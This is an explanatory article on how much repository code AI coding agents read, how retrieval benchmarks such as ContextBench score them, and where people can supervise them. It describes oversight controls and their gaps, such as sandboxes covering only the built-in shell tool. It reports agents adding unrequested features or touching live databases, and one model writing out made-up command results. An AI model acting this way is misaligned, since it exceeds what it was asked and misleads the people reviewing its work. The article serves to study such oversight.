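# How Much Context AI Coding Agents Need for Multi-Step Programming, and How Human Oversight Holds Up

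## How a coding agent reads a repository and how people supervise it

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a programming task in many steps. It searches a software project's files, opens and edits some of them, runs commands to check whether the edits work, and continues until the model writes a final message instead of another command. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Earlier assistants mostly completed the line a programmer was typing, whereas an agent may work for minutes or hours on a request such as "fix the failing tests".

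A repository holds a project's source code, tests and change history. A large one can contain a million lines, far more than a model can process at once. The person who gives a coding agent a task seldom follows every step it takes. Anyone who relies on an agent therefore needs to know how much of the repository it must read to change the code correctly, and where a person can still catch its mistakes.

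### The model and the software around it

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Engineers call the software around it the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model: the loop that alternates between calling the model and running commands, the tools, the safety controls, and the part that limits what the model receives. That limit matters because the model keeps no memory of a session between calls, so the harness usually sends the session so far with every call.

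All of that material is the context: instructions, code, command output, and the agent's own earlier work. Engineers measure it in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. For Google's Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. Code, with its brackets and abbreviated names, often has fewer words per token than prose. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. Both input and output count towards this limit, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's harness.

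### One bug fix, step by step

In an invented example, an accounting program has a million lines of code, and a customer in Auckland complains that exported invoices carry the previous day's date. Someone files an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests) and hands it to an agent. The token counts below are illustrative and assume ten tokens per line of code or output.

According to Bolin, Codex starts the context with general instructions and descriptions of the available tools. It then adds a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, followed by any standing instructions from the user or project, the current folder, and finally the issue. At this point the model has not received any source code from the accounting program.

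The model's first output is a request to search the repository for "invoice" near "export". The harness runs the search and appends the result, perhaps 150 matching lines with their file names, or 1,500 tokens. Finding the parts of a repository that bear on a task and adding them to the context is called retrieval. None of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined retrieves code through embeddings, which are numerical representations that many search systems use to match passages by meaning. The agents use plain text search, file-name patterns and parsers that identify the structure of code. The results therefore depend heavily on the wording of the search, and the first search may miss the export routine if the programmers called it "statement writer".

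Next the model requests the export routine, a small library of date functions, and the tests for exports. These three files total 1,200 lines and add another 12,000 tokens to the context. The server stores times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is 12 or 13 hours behind Auckland, and a function in the date library drops the time zone. The model has now decided where to make the change. Researchers use the term localization for identifying the files and functions to change. An agent can get this step wrong even if it reads every line correctly.

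The model rewrites a few lines of the date function, and the edit stays in the context along with the harness's confirmation. Then the tests run and return 300 lines of output. The export test passes, but a test for tax reports that used to pass now fails, because the tax module calls the same date function and relies on getting universal time. So the loop starts again, and the model searches for everything that calls the function (80 lines) and reads the tax module (500 lines). It undoes its first edit and converts the time zone inside the export routine instead. This time the tests pass, and the agent submits a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that goes to a reviewer before anyone merges it into the project.

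If each step adds *a* tokens and nothing is removed from the context, call number *n* carries *na* tokens, and the first *n* calls carry *an*(*n* + 1)/2 in total. After a hundred steps of 2,000 tokens each, the context holds 200,000 tokens, and the harness has sent about 10 million in total. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data Codex sends grows quadratically. Caching keeps the computation roughly linear, because the provider can reuse earlier work as long as the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million tokens of cached input for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. When the context nears the limit of the window, the harness usually replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction.

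The harness can also keep some reading out of the main session by giving it to a subagent, a separate model session with its own context that does part of a task and reports back. In the Auckland case, a subagent could have gone through every use of the date function and returned a paragraph. In Claude Code, the subagent's searches and file contents stay out of the main context and only its summary comes back, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. This saves space, but if the summary leaves out the tax module, nothing in the main session would show that the module matters.

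*Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a primer in a series by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts such material by whether a person, the model, or the agent software decides to load it. In the Auckland session, a person supplied the issue, the agent software loaded the standing instructions by rule, and the model picked the files. The model's choices are the least predictable of the three, and an agent that works unsupervised depends on them.

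### What fits, what the agent reads and what the task needs

The leading models of late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens, while repositories vary much more in size. TecAdmin lists 1,000,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's developer page for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, lists 1,050,000, and AI Toolbox, a third-party site, lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 models.

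| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, window (TecAdmin) | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, window (OpenAI) | 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 for input |
| Gemini 4 models, window (AI Toolbox) | 1,048,576 |
| Repository of 100,000 lines (estimate) | about 1 million |
| Repository of 1 million lines (estimate) | about 10 million |

The repository token figures are estimated from line counts, assuming 40 characters per line, including indentation, and Google's ratio of four characters per token. If lines averaged 30 or 50 characters, a million lines would come to 7.5 or 12.5 million tokens, so a large repository would still be several times the size of the context window. The coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues audited have roughly four million lines of code in total, so an average one would need a window three or four times the size of today's largest to hold its own source code.

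Vendors and the press often describe context windows by how much they could hold. The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* mentions a window able "to digest entire codebases". That is arithmetically true for a repository well under 100,000 lines, but it refers only to capacity, which is easy to mistake for two other quantities.

In the Auckland case, the agent read 1,700 lines of source files, some search results and some test output, which came to about 23,000 tokens on top of the standing instructions. The context window could have held forty times as much. An agent has permission to open any file in the project, but that doesn't mean it has read them all. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code says that Claude "sees your whole project", then describes it searching for relevant files and reading several. An agent can also read a lot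 without covering much code. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens* complains that Claude Code can use more than 100,000 tokens searching monitoring services, databases and source code. This is a testimonial on a sales page, not a measurement, though the mix of sources is plausible for debugging.

The other is what the task requires. For the Auckland bug this was perhaps 70 lines, or 700 of the 23,000 tokens: the part of the export routine that writes the date, the date function, the place where the program stores a customer's time zone, and the call in the tax module that ruled out the obvious fix. The agent could have read 23,000 tokens, or ten times as many, without ever opening the tax module, and a bigger context window would not have helped. Nobody could have listed those 70 lines beforehand. The agent found the tax module only because somebody had once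 written a test for it.

Context window size varies by product as well as by model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives Claude Opus 4.8 a window of 500,000 tokens in ordinary chat and a million in Claude Code. In Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 has a million-token window but starts to summarize at 500,000. But the Thoughtworks primer says that too much context makes agents less effective and more expensive, so it advises keeping context as small as possible.

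### What a test score measures

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for comparing coding agents, takes its tasks from real GitHub issues. The agent receives the text of an issue and the repository as it stood before the developers fixed it, but not the tests used to mark its work. Evaluators then apply the agent's change and run two groups of tests: those that failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. The resolve rate is the share of tasks solved.

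The method is easy to run, repeatable, and independent of any reviewer's taste, but it shows very little about the quality of the code. Suppose the agent had fixed the Auckland bug by adding 13 hours to the date of every invoice with a New Zealand address. A test with one Auckland invoice from January would pass, but the fix would be an hour off in winter, and customers in Fiji would still get the wrong date. The next programmer to work on the export routine would also have to figure out what the 13 was for, and the score wouldn't reflect that extra work.

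The score also misses most of what the agent did without being asked. An agent that also redesigned the invoice layout would get full marks if no test covered the layout. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with agents, identifies unwanted features as one reason agents' pull requests are rejected. The tests are even less likely to catch actions that leave no trace in the submitted code, such as a query to a live customer database. Mini-SWE-agent is a harness of about 100 lines whose only safety controls are caps on cost and on the number of steps. Barbaste and colleagues note that its reported scores are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The scores are self-reported and come from different models, but they suggest that a benchmark of this type can detect little of what a permission system or an undo function does.

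SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks checked by human annotators, lost its standing as a measure of the best models after OpenAI published an audit in February 2026. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and that of the 138 often-failed problems it audited, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

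### Four points at which a person can supervise

People have to check what the tests don't cover. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of professional developers, distinguishes four forms of oversight, in the order they occur during a task: control set up in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring, and review afterwards.

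A person can set limits on a coding agent beforehand by writing instructions or by configuring the harness to block certain actions, and blocking is the stronger of the two. Instructions can go in a file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads at the start of each session. Writing "Never change the tax module" there makes a change to that module less likely, but the model may still misread the instruction or fail to apply it. A block does not depend on how the model interprets anything, but it may not cover every tool. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions.

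Next, the developer and the agent agree on a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the repository and proposes changes without editing the source files. For the Auckland bug, the plan would have named the date function, and a developer who knew the tax module could have objected before the agent wrote any code. A mistake about where the bug is is easiest to correct at this stage, provided the developer knows the code well enough to notice it.

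While a coding agent works, a person can watch its output and interrupt, or approve its actions one at a time. In manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt, which asks the person to approve an action before it runs, for file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews most actions instead and blocks those it classifies as risky. Recent versions start in auto mode by default in the terminal, so developers who want to approve each step have to choose manual mode. Approval in advance matters most when an action can't be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore the old version, but according to Anthropic's guide, it has no such copy of a remote database or a live service.

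Finally, a person reviews the finished code, usually in a pull request. The reviewer sees the lines the agent removed and added, and often the test results and the agent's own description of the change. The changed lines don't show which files the agent opened. A reviewer of the first Auckland fix would have seen a tidy correction to a date function and, without the failing test, would have had to remember that the tax module calls that function.

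## Which code agents read before they edit: ContextBench

The 70 lines that mattered for the Auckland bug came from an invented example. *ContextBench*, a benchmark released in February 2026 with corresponding authors at University College London, gives similar counts for real bugs. For each of 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories, experienced programmers marked the code a developer needs to resolve the issue, called the gold context. The researchers then logged what several coding agents opened and compared it with the gold context.

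The gold contexts total 522,115 lines, an average of about 460 lines in four files per task. At ten tokens per line, that is 4,600 tokens, less than half a percent of a million-token window. Python tasks average 225 lines and C tasks more than 900, though a few very large tasks could be raising these averages. The necessary code still nearly always fits in the window, and the hard part is finding it.

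### How the annotators marked the necessary code

The researchers pooled 4,497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks, removed duplicates, and kept the hard ones, favoring issues that few agents had solved and fixes that touched many files or files far apart in the project. The results therefore describe harder issues than a typical set of bug reports would contain.

An annotator started from the developers' own fix and traced calls to other functions and classes, inheritance and data flow from each edit, marking whatever the fix depended on. This took about 40 minutes per issue on average. GPT-5 then tried five times to write a fix using only the marked code. If at least one attempt passed all the tests, the context counted as sufficient, and a second annotator deleted anything that looked redundant. If all five failed, two more annotators traced the code again, one after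 the other, and the three then agreed on a final version. Some gold contexts therefore rest on agreement between annotators rather than on a working fix.

The sufficiency test can also be too lenient, because a model that remembers a fix from its training may be able to write it from an incomplete context. OpenAI's audit makes such memorization a real possibility. The researchers claim only that a gold context is compact and that they checked it, not that it is the smallest possible.

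### Recall, precision and F1

Let *G* be the set of gold lines and *A* the set of lines the agent retrieved. Then:

- Recall = |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|, the share of the gold lines that the agent retrieved.
- Precision = |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*A*|, the share of the retrieved lines that are gold.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

If the 70 necessary lines in the Auckland case are the gold context, an agent that retrieves all 1,700 lines of the source files has a recall of 1, a precision of 70/1,700, or 0.04, and an F1 of 0.08. An agent that retrieves 100 lines, 35 of them gold, has a recall of 0.5, a precision of 0.35 and an F1 of 0.41, five times as high. But the formula counts all missing lines the same, and if the 35 lines the second agent missed include the call in the tax module, it may well break the tax reports.

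*ContextBench* reports these scores for files, blocks (functions and classes) and lines. Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the code it had used to write the fix. The main scores compare this list with the gold context. A separate log records everything the agent opened.

### Shell commands, embeddings and graphs

The researchers ran five agents on a subset of 500 tasks, all with GPT-5, so that only the harness differed. Mini-SWE-agent, the very small harness described in the previous section, gives the model only shell commands. It is also the standard agent on SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). The model searches by keyword with a program such as grep, as in the Auckland session. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) points out that the weakness of this method is that it treats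 code as unstructured text, so the agent has to run more searches to rediscover which function calls which.

Agentless, which the researchers class as embedding-based, narrows its search in fixed stages, from files to functions to lines. An embedding-based search might have found the Auckland export routine even under the name "statement writer". SWE-agent and OpenHands have special commands for opening files and moving around in them.

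Prometheus goes furthest. It parses the repository into a graph database of code elements and their relations, and gives the model ten tools for following the links, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of 13 agents. A graph tool can replace several text searches. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes one such tool, CodeGraph, which returns the callers of a function, the code that depends on it and the test files that cover a given source file. If the Auckland agent had used such a tool to look up the callers of the date function, it could have found the tax module before its first edit. According to *LARGER* (2026), graph search works best where the evidence is sparse and several links away from the starting point.

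| Agent (all with GPT-5) | File F1 | Block F1 | Line F1 | Line recall | Line precision | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent (shell) | 0.634 | 0.375 | 0.312 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 47.2% |
| Agentless (embeddings) | 0.390 | 0.242 | 0.376 | 0.461 | 0.318 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent (file navigation) | 0.544 | 0.285 | 0.208 | 0.476 | 0.228 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands (file navigation) | 0.463 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 49.0% |
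| Prometheus (graph) | 0.403 | 0.285 | 0.231 | 0.584 | 0.195 | 51.2% |

The shell agent has the best F1 for files and blocks, and only Agentless beats it on lines. That lead is doubtful because the Agentless line F1 may have been calculated differently. ContextBench calculates each score per task and then averages across tasks, which normally gives a lower F1 than applying the F1 formula to the average recall and precision. Every other agent's line F1 is lower in this way, but the Agentless figure exactly matches the formula's result.

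Yet Prometheus resolved the most issues, 51.2% against the shell agent's 47.2%, despite a lower F1 at all three levels. Chance could explain that gap of 20 tasks out of 500, but it might also be real. F1 falls with every unnecessary line an agent lists, whereas the tests are unaffected by how much the agent read. Prometheus listed more irrelevant code but missed slightly fewer gold files, with a file recall of 0.717 against 0.682. The harnesses also differ in how they edit and test, so the difference in resolve rate may not come from retrieval.

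The researchers conclude that current harnesses may be over-engineered for context retrieval, which is reasonable given these retrieval scores. That doesn't mean the extra machinery is useless for fixing bugs. One of the corresponding authors, He Ye, also co-wrote the paper that introduced Prometheus, so the retrieval result runs against the team's interest.

Two failures show how an agent's search can go wrong. OpenHands worked on an issue in Django, a Python web framework, about database time-zone settings that had no effect. It searched for a function that exists only in the MySQL code and then looked only at that code, although a directory listing had also shown folders for SQLite and Oracle. It reproduced the bug in SQLite but fixed it in MySQL. Prometheus worked on an issue in Requests, a Python library for web requests. It read two methods of a dictionary class but not the constructor,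 then passed the constructor something it couldn't accept, and 26 tests failed.

### How four models read

In a second comparison, the researchers used the same shell agent but varied the model. All four models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

| Model | Steps | Lines per step | Line recall | Line precision | Gold code opened but not listed | Resolve rate | Cost per task |
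|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 119 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 17.9% | 47.2% | $0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.4 | 30 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 19.6% | 53.0% | $0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 26 | 0.313 | 0.529 | 43.1% | 36.4% | $0.38 |
| Devstral 2 | 22.2 | 12 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 43.5% | 40.2% | $0.91 |

Changing the model moved the resolve rate by almost 17 points, compared with 6 for changing the harness. GPT-5 read about 119 lines at each of 6 steps, while Devstral 2, from the French company Mistral, read about 12 lines at each of 22 steps. Devstral 2 read less than half as much code in total but cost twice as much, because every step is another call to the model.

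Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in between and resolved the most issues. The researchers credit its balanced way of reading, but four models are too few to show that this was the cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro read in pieces of nearly the same size and came last, and Claude may simply be better at programming. The Devstral figures are also problematic because the model often wrote out a whole debugging session in one response, with made-up command results. In one case, the harness counted 107 actions in a response that should have contained one. The researchers suspect that Devstral's training included benchmark tasks or didn't match the way this harness works.

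All four models also opened gold code that they later left off their lists. GPT-5 and Claude each left off a bit under a fifth of the gold code they had opened, and the other two left off more than two fifths. The researchers describe this as context that the model found and then didn't use, but the list is only the model's own account of what it relied on. A model could read a function, base its fix on it and still not list it. Separating finding code from using it requires giving the agent the right location at the start, as the experiment in the next section does.

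The closest test with 2026 models found a similar gap. *VulContextBench* (September 2026) uses security tasks instead of bug reports. Its seven models, among them Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, opened between 73% and 92% of the gold blocks but cited between 9% and 36% of them in their final answers. Kimi K3 opened the most gold blocks but ranked third on the F1 score for what it cited. At most a fifth of the blocks the models opened were gold.

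### How far to trust a gold context

A bug can have more than one correct fix, and different fixes might require reading different code. The researchers checked this on 82 tasks by collecting equivalent fixes that passed the tests and tracing a gold context from each. They compared the contexts by Jaccard similarity, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union. The average was 0.95, about what two 40-line contexts score when they share 39 lines.

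This is good evidence that the wording of a fix hardly affects the gold context. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of fixes, because the sampled fixes were equivalent in meaning and the same tracing procedure produced both contexts. A fix in another part of the program would lead the annotators to different code.

Starting from a known solution also leaves out the code that rules out a wrong one. The correct Auckland fix changes the export routine and leaves the date function alone. An annotator who traced its dependencies would reach the date function but might not mark the tax module, which matters only to someone considering a change to the date function. An agent that checked the tax module would then lose precision. Gold contexts are best read as the code needed to write a fix that is already known, so an agent still looking for the fix needs somewhat more.

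### Starting from a failed test or a review comment, and knowing when to stop

The 345 search tasks in *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) start from points in a programmer's work other than a written issue: a failed test, a reviewer's comment, a pull request that needs matching tests, or an edit that makes changes necessary elsewhere. These queries are more realistic than usual. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) notes that most code-search benchmarks use documentation strings, web questions or contest problems instead of repository changes. *Agent Retrieval Bench* scores retrieval by whole file and doesn't evaluate any repair.

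No search method was best in every case. Over all 345 tasks, the best embedding model ranked 70% of the gold files in its top 20, compared with 45% for BM25, a standard keyword ranking that gives more weight to rare words. For failed tests, the best method was a repository map, which ranks files by names, symbols and references. The error output usually mentions the test, while the bug is in another file that the test depends on, and a repository map can capture that dependency.

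Qin and Xie also looked at logs from OpenAI's Codex on 287 of the tasks. Codex opened no gold files in 27% of them with GPT-5.4 and in 29% with GPT-5.5. These models are newer than those in *ContextBench*. The file accesses were reconstructed from logs and may be incomplete. In 17% of the tasks, the embedding model's top 20 contained a gold file that Codex with GPT-5.4 had missed, and in 10% Codex found one that the embedding model had missed. After opening the right file, an agent still has to find the relevant code in it. The typical gold file had 515 lines, and where annotators had marked the relevant passage, it typically took up 27 lines, or about 5% of its file.

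Sometimes a search should return nothing because the repository doesn't contain the cause of the issue. The benchmark has 50 issues that the project's maintainers attributed to another library, an external service, or a user's mistake. In another 32 cases, the researchers paired an issue with the wrong repository. They tested three search programs, each set to return nothing if its best match scored below a threshold. A keyword-based program correctly returned nothing for all 32 mismatched cases but for only 34% of the 50 real ones. When the researchers set the threshold using real cases alone, every program did worse overall than if it had always returned something, because it also returned nothing for many searches that had an answer.

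An issue caused by another library uses the same words as one caused by the project itself, so a low match score is a poor warning sign. The experiment tested ranking programs, not agents, and a model that reads the code might notice that the fault is in another library. If it doesn't, it will probably change the repository, and a reviewer will have to catch the mistake.

### Supplying code at the start or letting the agent search

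If agents miss files that a search program would find, the harness could run the search first and put the results in the context. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CodeNib* on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in mini-SWE-agent. They compared five ways of supplying context, including two based on their own search system, and capped spending on each run at one dollar.

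| What the agent received at the start | Issues resolved, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Only the issue; the agent searches on demand | 66 |
| Code found by BM25 | 63 |
| A repository map from the coding tool Aider | 56 |
| Code found by CodeNib's embedding search | 69 |
| The same CodeNib results, removed after the agent first reads a source file | 79 |

Supplying code and leaving it in the context made little difference, and code from two of the three sources gave worse results than supplying none. *CodeGrep* (2026), which trains a model to retrieve code for agents, offers a plausible explanation: an agent can often find a missing file with its own tools, but an irrelevant file stays in the context and distracts it.

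The version that removed the results did best, mainly because its shorter context made each step cheaper, so more runs reached a fix before the money ran out. It submitted fixes for 98 tasks, against 81 for the agent that searched on demand, and 81% of each agent's fixes were correct. It resolved 22 tasks that the on-demand agent didn't, and the on-demand agent resolved 9 that it didn't, a difference that would happen by chance about three times in a hundred. But 92 of the tasks came from Django, and once Yu and colleagues allowed for results clustering by repository, the difference was no longer clearly above zero. With two dollars per task on the 108 tasks from other projects, it resolved 50 and the on-demand agent 46. Preparing CodeNib's indexes took another 149 seconds per task on average, almost as long as the agent's own run, and the dollar limit didn't cover this preparation.

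In *The Physical Cost of Context*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers, measured how such choices affect computation. They ran open models on a single Nvidia desktop machine and estimated the energy its graphics processor used. When the agent only had to locate the relevant code, giving it ten retrieved blocks at the start cut model calls by 36% and energy by 33%. On 450 separate tasks, accuracy stayed about the same. When the agent also had to write a fix, the advantage disappeared. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agent given the blocks made almost as many calls as it did without them, used 7% more energy and resolved 29 issues instead of 30.

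The same 100 tasks show how a shorter context can cost more. Yu and colleagues replaced all command output older than the last five results with a short placeholder, a technique known as observation masking. The amount of text sent to the model fell by a third, but energy use more than doubled. The reason is the cache, which only helps up to the first change in the prompt. With every new result, the sixth-latest one turns into a placeholder, so the machine has to process everything after it again, even though it had already processed most of that text. If *P* is the number of tokens sent and *H* the number served from the cache, the machine has to process

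*U* = *P* − *H*

tokens afresh. Masking lowered *P* by 75,100 tokens per task and *H* by 135,900, so *U* rose by 60,800, to about seven times its earlier level. The agent also resolved 26 issues instead of 29.

This result depends on how well the cache works. Without a cache, masking would have saved computation, and the researchers estimate that it breaks even when the cache delivers 55% of the reuse they observed. On commercial services with cached pricing, masking costs much more than leaving the context unmasked. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, the same token counts would cost about 12 cents per task without masking and 58 cents with it.

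## How little code is enough to make an edit: an experiment with known locations

The agents in *ContextBench* had to find the code before they could change it. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) tested editing alone. It gave a model the files that the developers had changed and varied only how much of each file the model could see.

He used every SWE-bench Verified task in which the developers' fix changed at least two files. There were 71, and he dropped one because even the developers' fix failed in its test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the issue and the code in one prompt and replied with edits. It couldn't search, open other files or run tests, though it had up to two chances to correct an edit that didn't match the text of the file. The code came in three versions:

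- Whole files: each changed file in full.
- Edited code plus outlines: the functions and classes the developers had changed, with the rest of each file cut down to class outlines and function signatures (a function's name and parameters).
- Edited code alone: the same functions and classes, with the rest deleted.

Before calling the model, Sam-Bodden checked that every line the developers had replaced appeared word for word in all three versions, so the known fix was always possible. For the Auckland bug, the three versions would have been the whole export file, the export routine plus a list of its neighbors, and little more than the routine. None would have included the date library or the tax module, because the correct fix changes neither.

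| What the model saw | Tasks resolved, of 70 | Mean context (tokens) | Context tokens per resolved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 | 25,426 | 93,700 |
| Edited code plus outlines | 23 | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| Edited code alone | 25 | 6,876 | 19,300 |

The last column divides the total context used, including for failed tasks, by the number of tasks resolved. That is 25,426 × 70 / 19, or about 93,700 tokens, for whole files and 6,876 × 70 / 25, or about 19,300, for edited code alone. Whole files therefore used 4.9 times as much context per resolved task. Their contexts were 3.7 times as long, which Sam-Bodden controlled. The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from resolving 19 tasks instead of 25, and that difference could be due to chance.

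### Is 25 really more than 19?

All three versions faced the same 70 tasks, so the tasks that two versions both resolved, or both failed, don't help to show which is better. McNemar's test looks only at the others. Edited code alone resolved seven tasks that whole files didn't, and whole files resolved one that edited code alone didn't. If the two versions were equally good, each of those eight tasks would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to one, in either direction, would be

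*p* = 2 × (1 + 8) / 2⁸ = 0.070

Researchers usually want a *p*-value below 0.05, and Sam-Bodden doesn't claim a difference. The other comparisons are further from that threshold. Outlines beat whole files by seven tasks to three (*p* = 0.344), and edited code alone beat outlines by six to four (*p* = 0.754).

Before collecting any data, Sam-Bodden recorded a prediction that outlines would beat edited code alone. They didn't, but the experiment could only have detected a large benefit. The two versions had different results on ten tasks, and one version would have had to win nine of them to reach statistical significance, a net gain of eight tasks or 11 percentage points. A smaller benefit from outlines is still possible, and so is a real difference between whole files and the shorter contexts.

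Outlines may also help an agent find code, which this experiment didn't test. *BLAgent* (2026), a system for locating bugs, gives its agent outlines because full files slowed the agent down and often overflowed its context.

### Identical runs with different results

In a follow-up, Sam-Bodden added a short trace of the calls made by the edited functions and, for comparison, reran the version with the edited code alone. The version with the trace resolved 26 tasks and the rerun resolved 23, which again is not a significant difference. Although the rerun used the same prompts and settings as the original run, the outcome changed for six of the 70 tasks (about 9%). Four that had been resolved now failed, and two that had failed were now resolved.

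Deleting almost three quarters of the context changed the outcome of eight tasks, but repeating the run with nothing changed also altered the outcome of six. This happened even at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next token. In practice, rounding and the way a provider groups requests on its hardware can change which token is most probable.

If each changed outcome is equally likely to go either way, *n* changes produce a net shift with a standard deviation of √*n*. For six changes, that is 2.4 tasks, more than the gap between outlines and edited code alone. If 9% of outcomes changed on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, there would be about 45 changes and a standard deviation of 6.7 tasks, or 1.3 percentage points. A two-point lead based on one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence that the leading agent is better.

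Larger studies found similar variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two harnesses and at two temperatures, ten times each on all 500 tasks. Within each setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature 0 didn't remove the variation. They estimate that an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. In one pair of runs on a Django issue, the model's output was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file, the other searched a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug. On web development tasks, *WatchPoint* (2026) found that 11.5% of outcomes changed between matching runs of one model, and 12.7% changed for another.

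A team choosing an agent for its own work faces the same problem. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than the averages varied between pairings, and they estimate that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. But keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the task's data rules, reliably gave a better program, so a team can benefit from repeated runs without knowing which agent is best.

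### Source code against prose summaries

An agent could also save space by reading a description of the code instead of the code. Sam-Bodden tested this with 45 questions about how 15 classes from three Python projects behave. He drew the questions from the classes' tests, which the answering model never saw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question using each type of material, and a model from another company graded the answers.

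| What the model read | Correct answers, of 45 | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 27 | 1,124 |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 165 |
| Summary by a small Qwen model | 4 | 180 |
| Signatures and built-in documentation | 6 | 212 |

This difference is far too large to be chance. For each set of summaries, 23 questions were answered correctly from the source code but incorrectly from the summaries, and the reverse never happened. Sam-Bodden concludes that the problem is summaries themselves, since a much stronger writer did no better. But both writers were limited to 180 tokens, about a sixth of the length of the source, so even the stronger one may not have had room for the necessary details.

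In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) show that longer descriptions can work much better. They refined the instructions for writing descriptions until a model could rebuild a file from its description and pass the file's tests. On 11 tasks, they withheld the source file and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to fix the issue. It passed 8% of the tests on average with the issue alone, 21% with an ordinary description and 71% with a refined one. However, a faithful description of a single file is about as long as the file.

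When the agent could read the source, the descriptions stopped helping. On 58 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash resolved 33 with the issue alone and 29 with a short description added, which isn't a significant difference. Descriptions were useful when they contained something the code didn't. In one program written for the study, access rules were supposed to apply in order of priority, but the existing code took the first match. A model asked to add a function that followed the intended rule failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. Unlike these descriptions of code, the summaries a harness makes of an agent's own session have to preserve things such as instructions and failed attempts.

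### Minimal sufficient context

Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026), in *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, chose which code to keep by testing the fixes a model wrote with it, whereas Sam-Bodden looked at what the developers had edited. A subset of the code that a search program retrieves for an issue is sufficient if a model given that subset, the issue and the suspected location of the fault can write a fix that passes the tests. A sufficient subset is minimal if removing any single piece makes it insufficient. A minimal subset need not be the smallest possible, because two different helper functions might each be enough for a fix.

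Trying every subset of 50 pieces would take 2⁵⁰ attempts, about a quadrillion, so Jia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which combines and varies promising subsets until one works. They then removed files, functions and blocks of code for as long as the fixes still passed. Because model output varies, a subset counted as sufficient only if at least half of several attempts succeeded. They started with 10,000 issues and found a sufficient context for 3,157. On average, the model needed 4.15 of 49.6 retrieved pieces, and in contexts of more than 200 pieces it needed under 2%. These averages exclude the issues for which they found no sufficient context, some of which may have needed more code.

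The search relies on the tests and the developers' fix, so an agent can't use it on a new bug. Jia and colleagues used its results to train a small model that picks the useful pieces from the issue and the retrieved code. They then compared three kinds of context on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Model writing the fix | No supporting code | All retrieved code | Selected code |
|---|---|---|---|
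| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 231 | 239 | 261 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 193 | 200 | 210 |
| GPT-5.2 | 262 | 266 | 289 |
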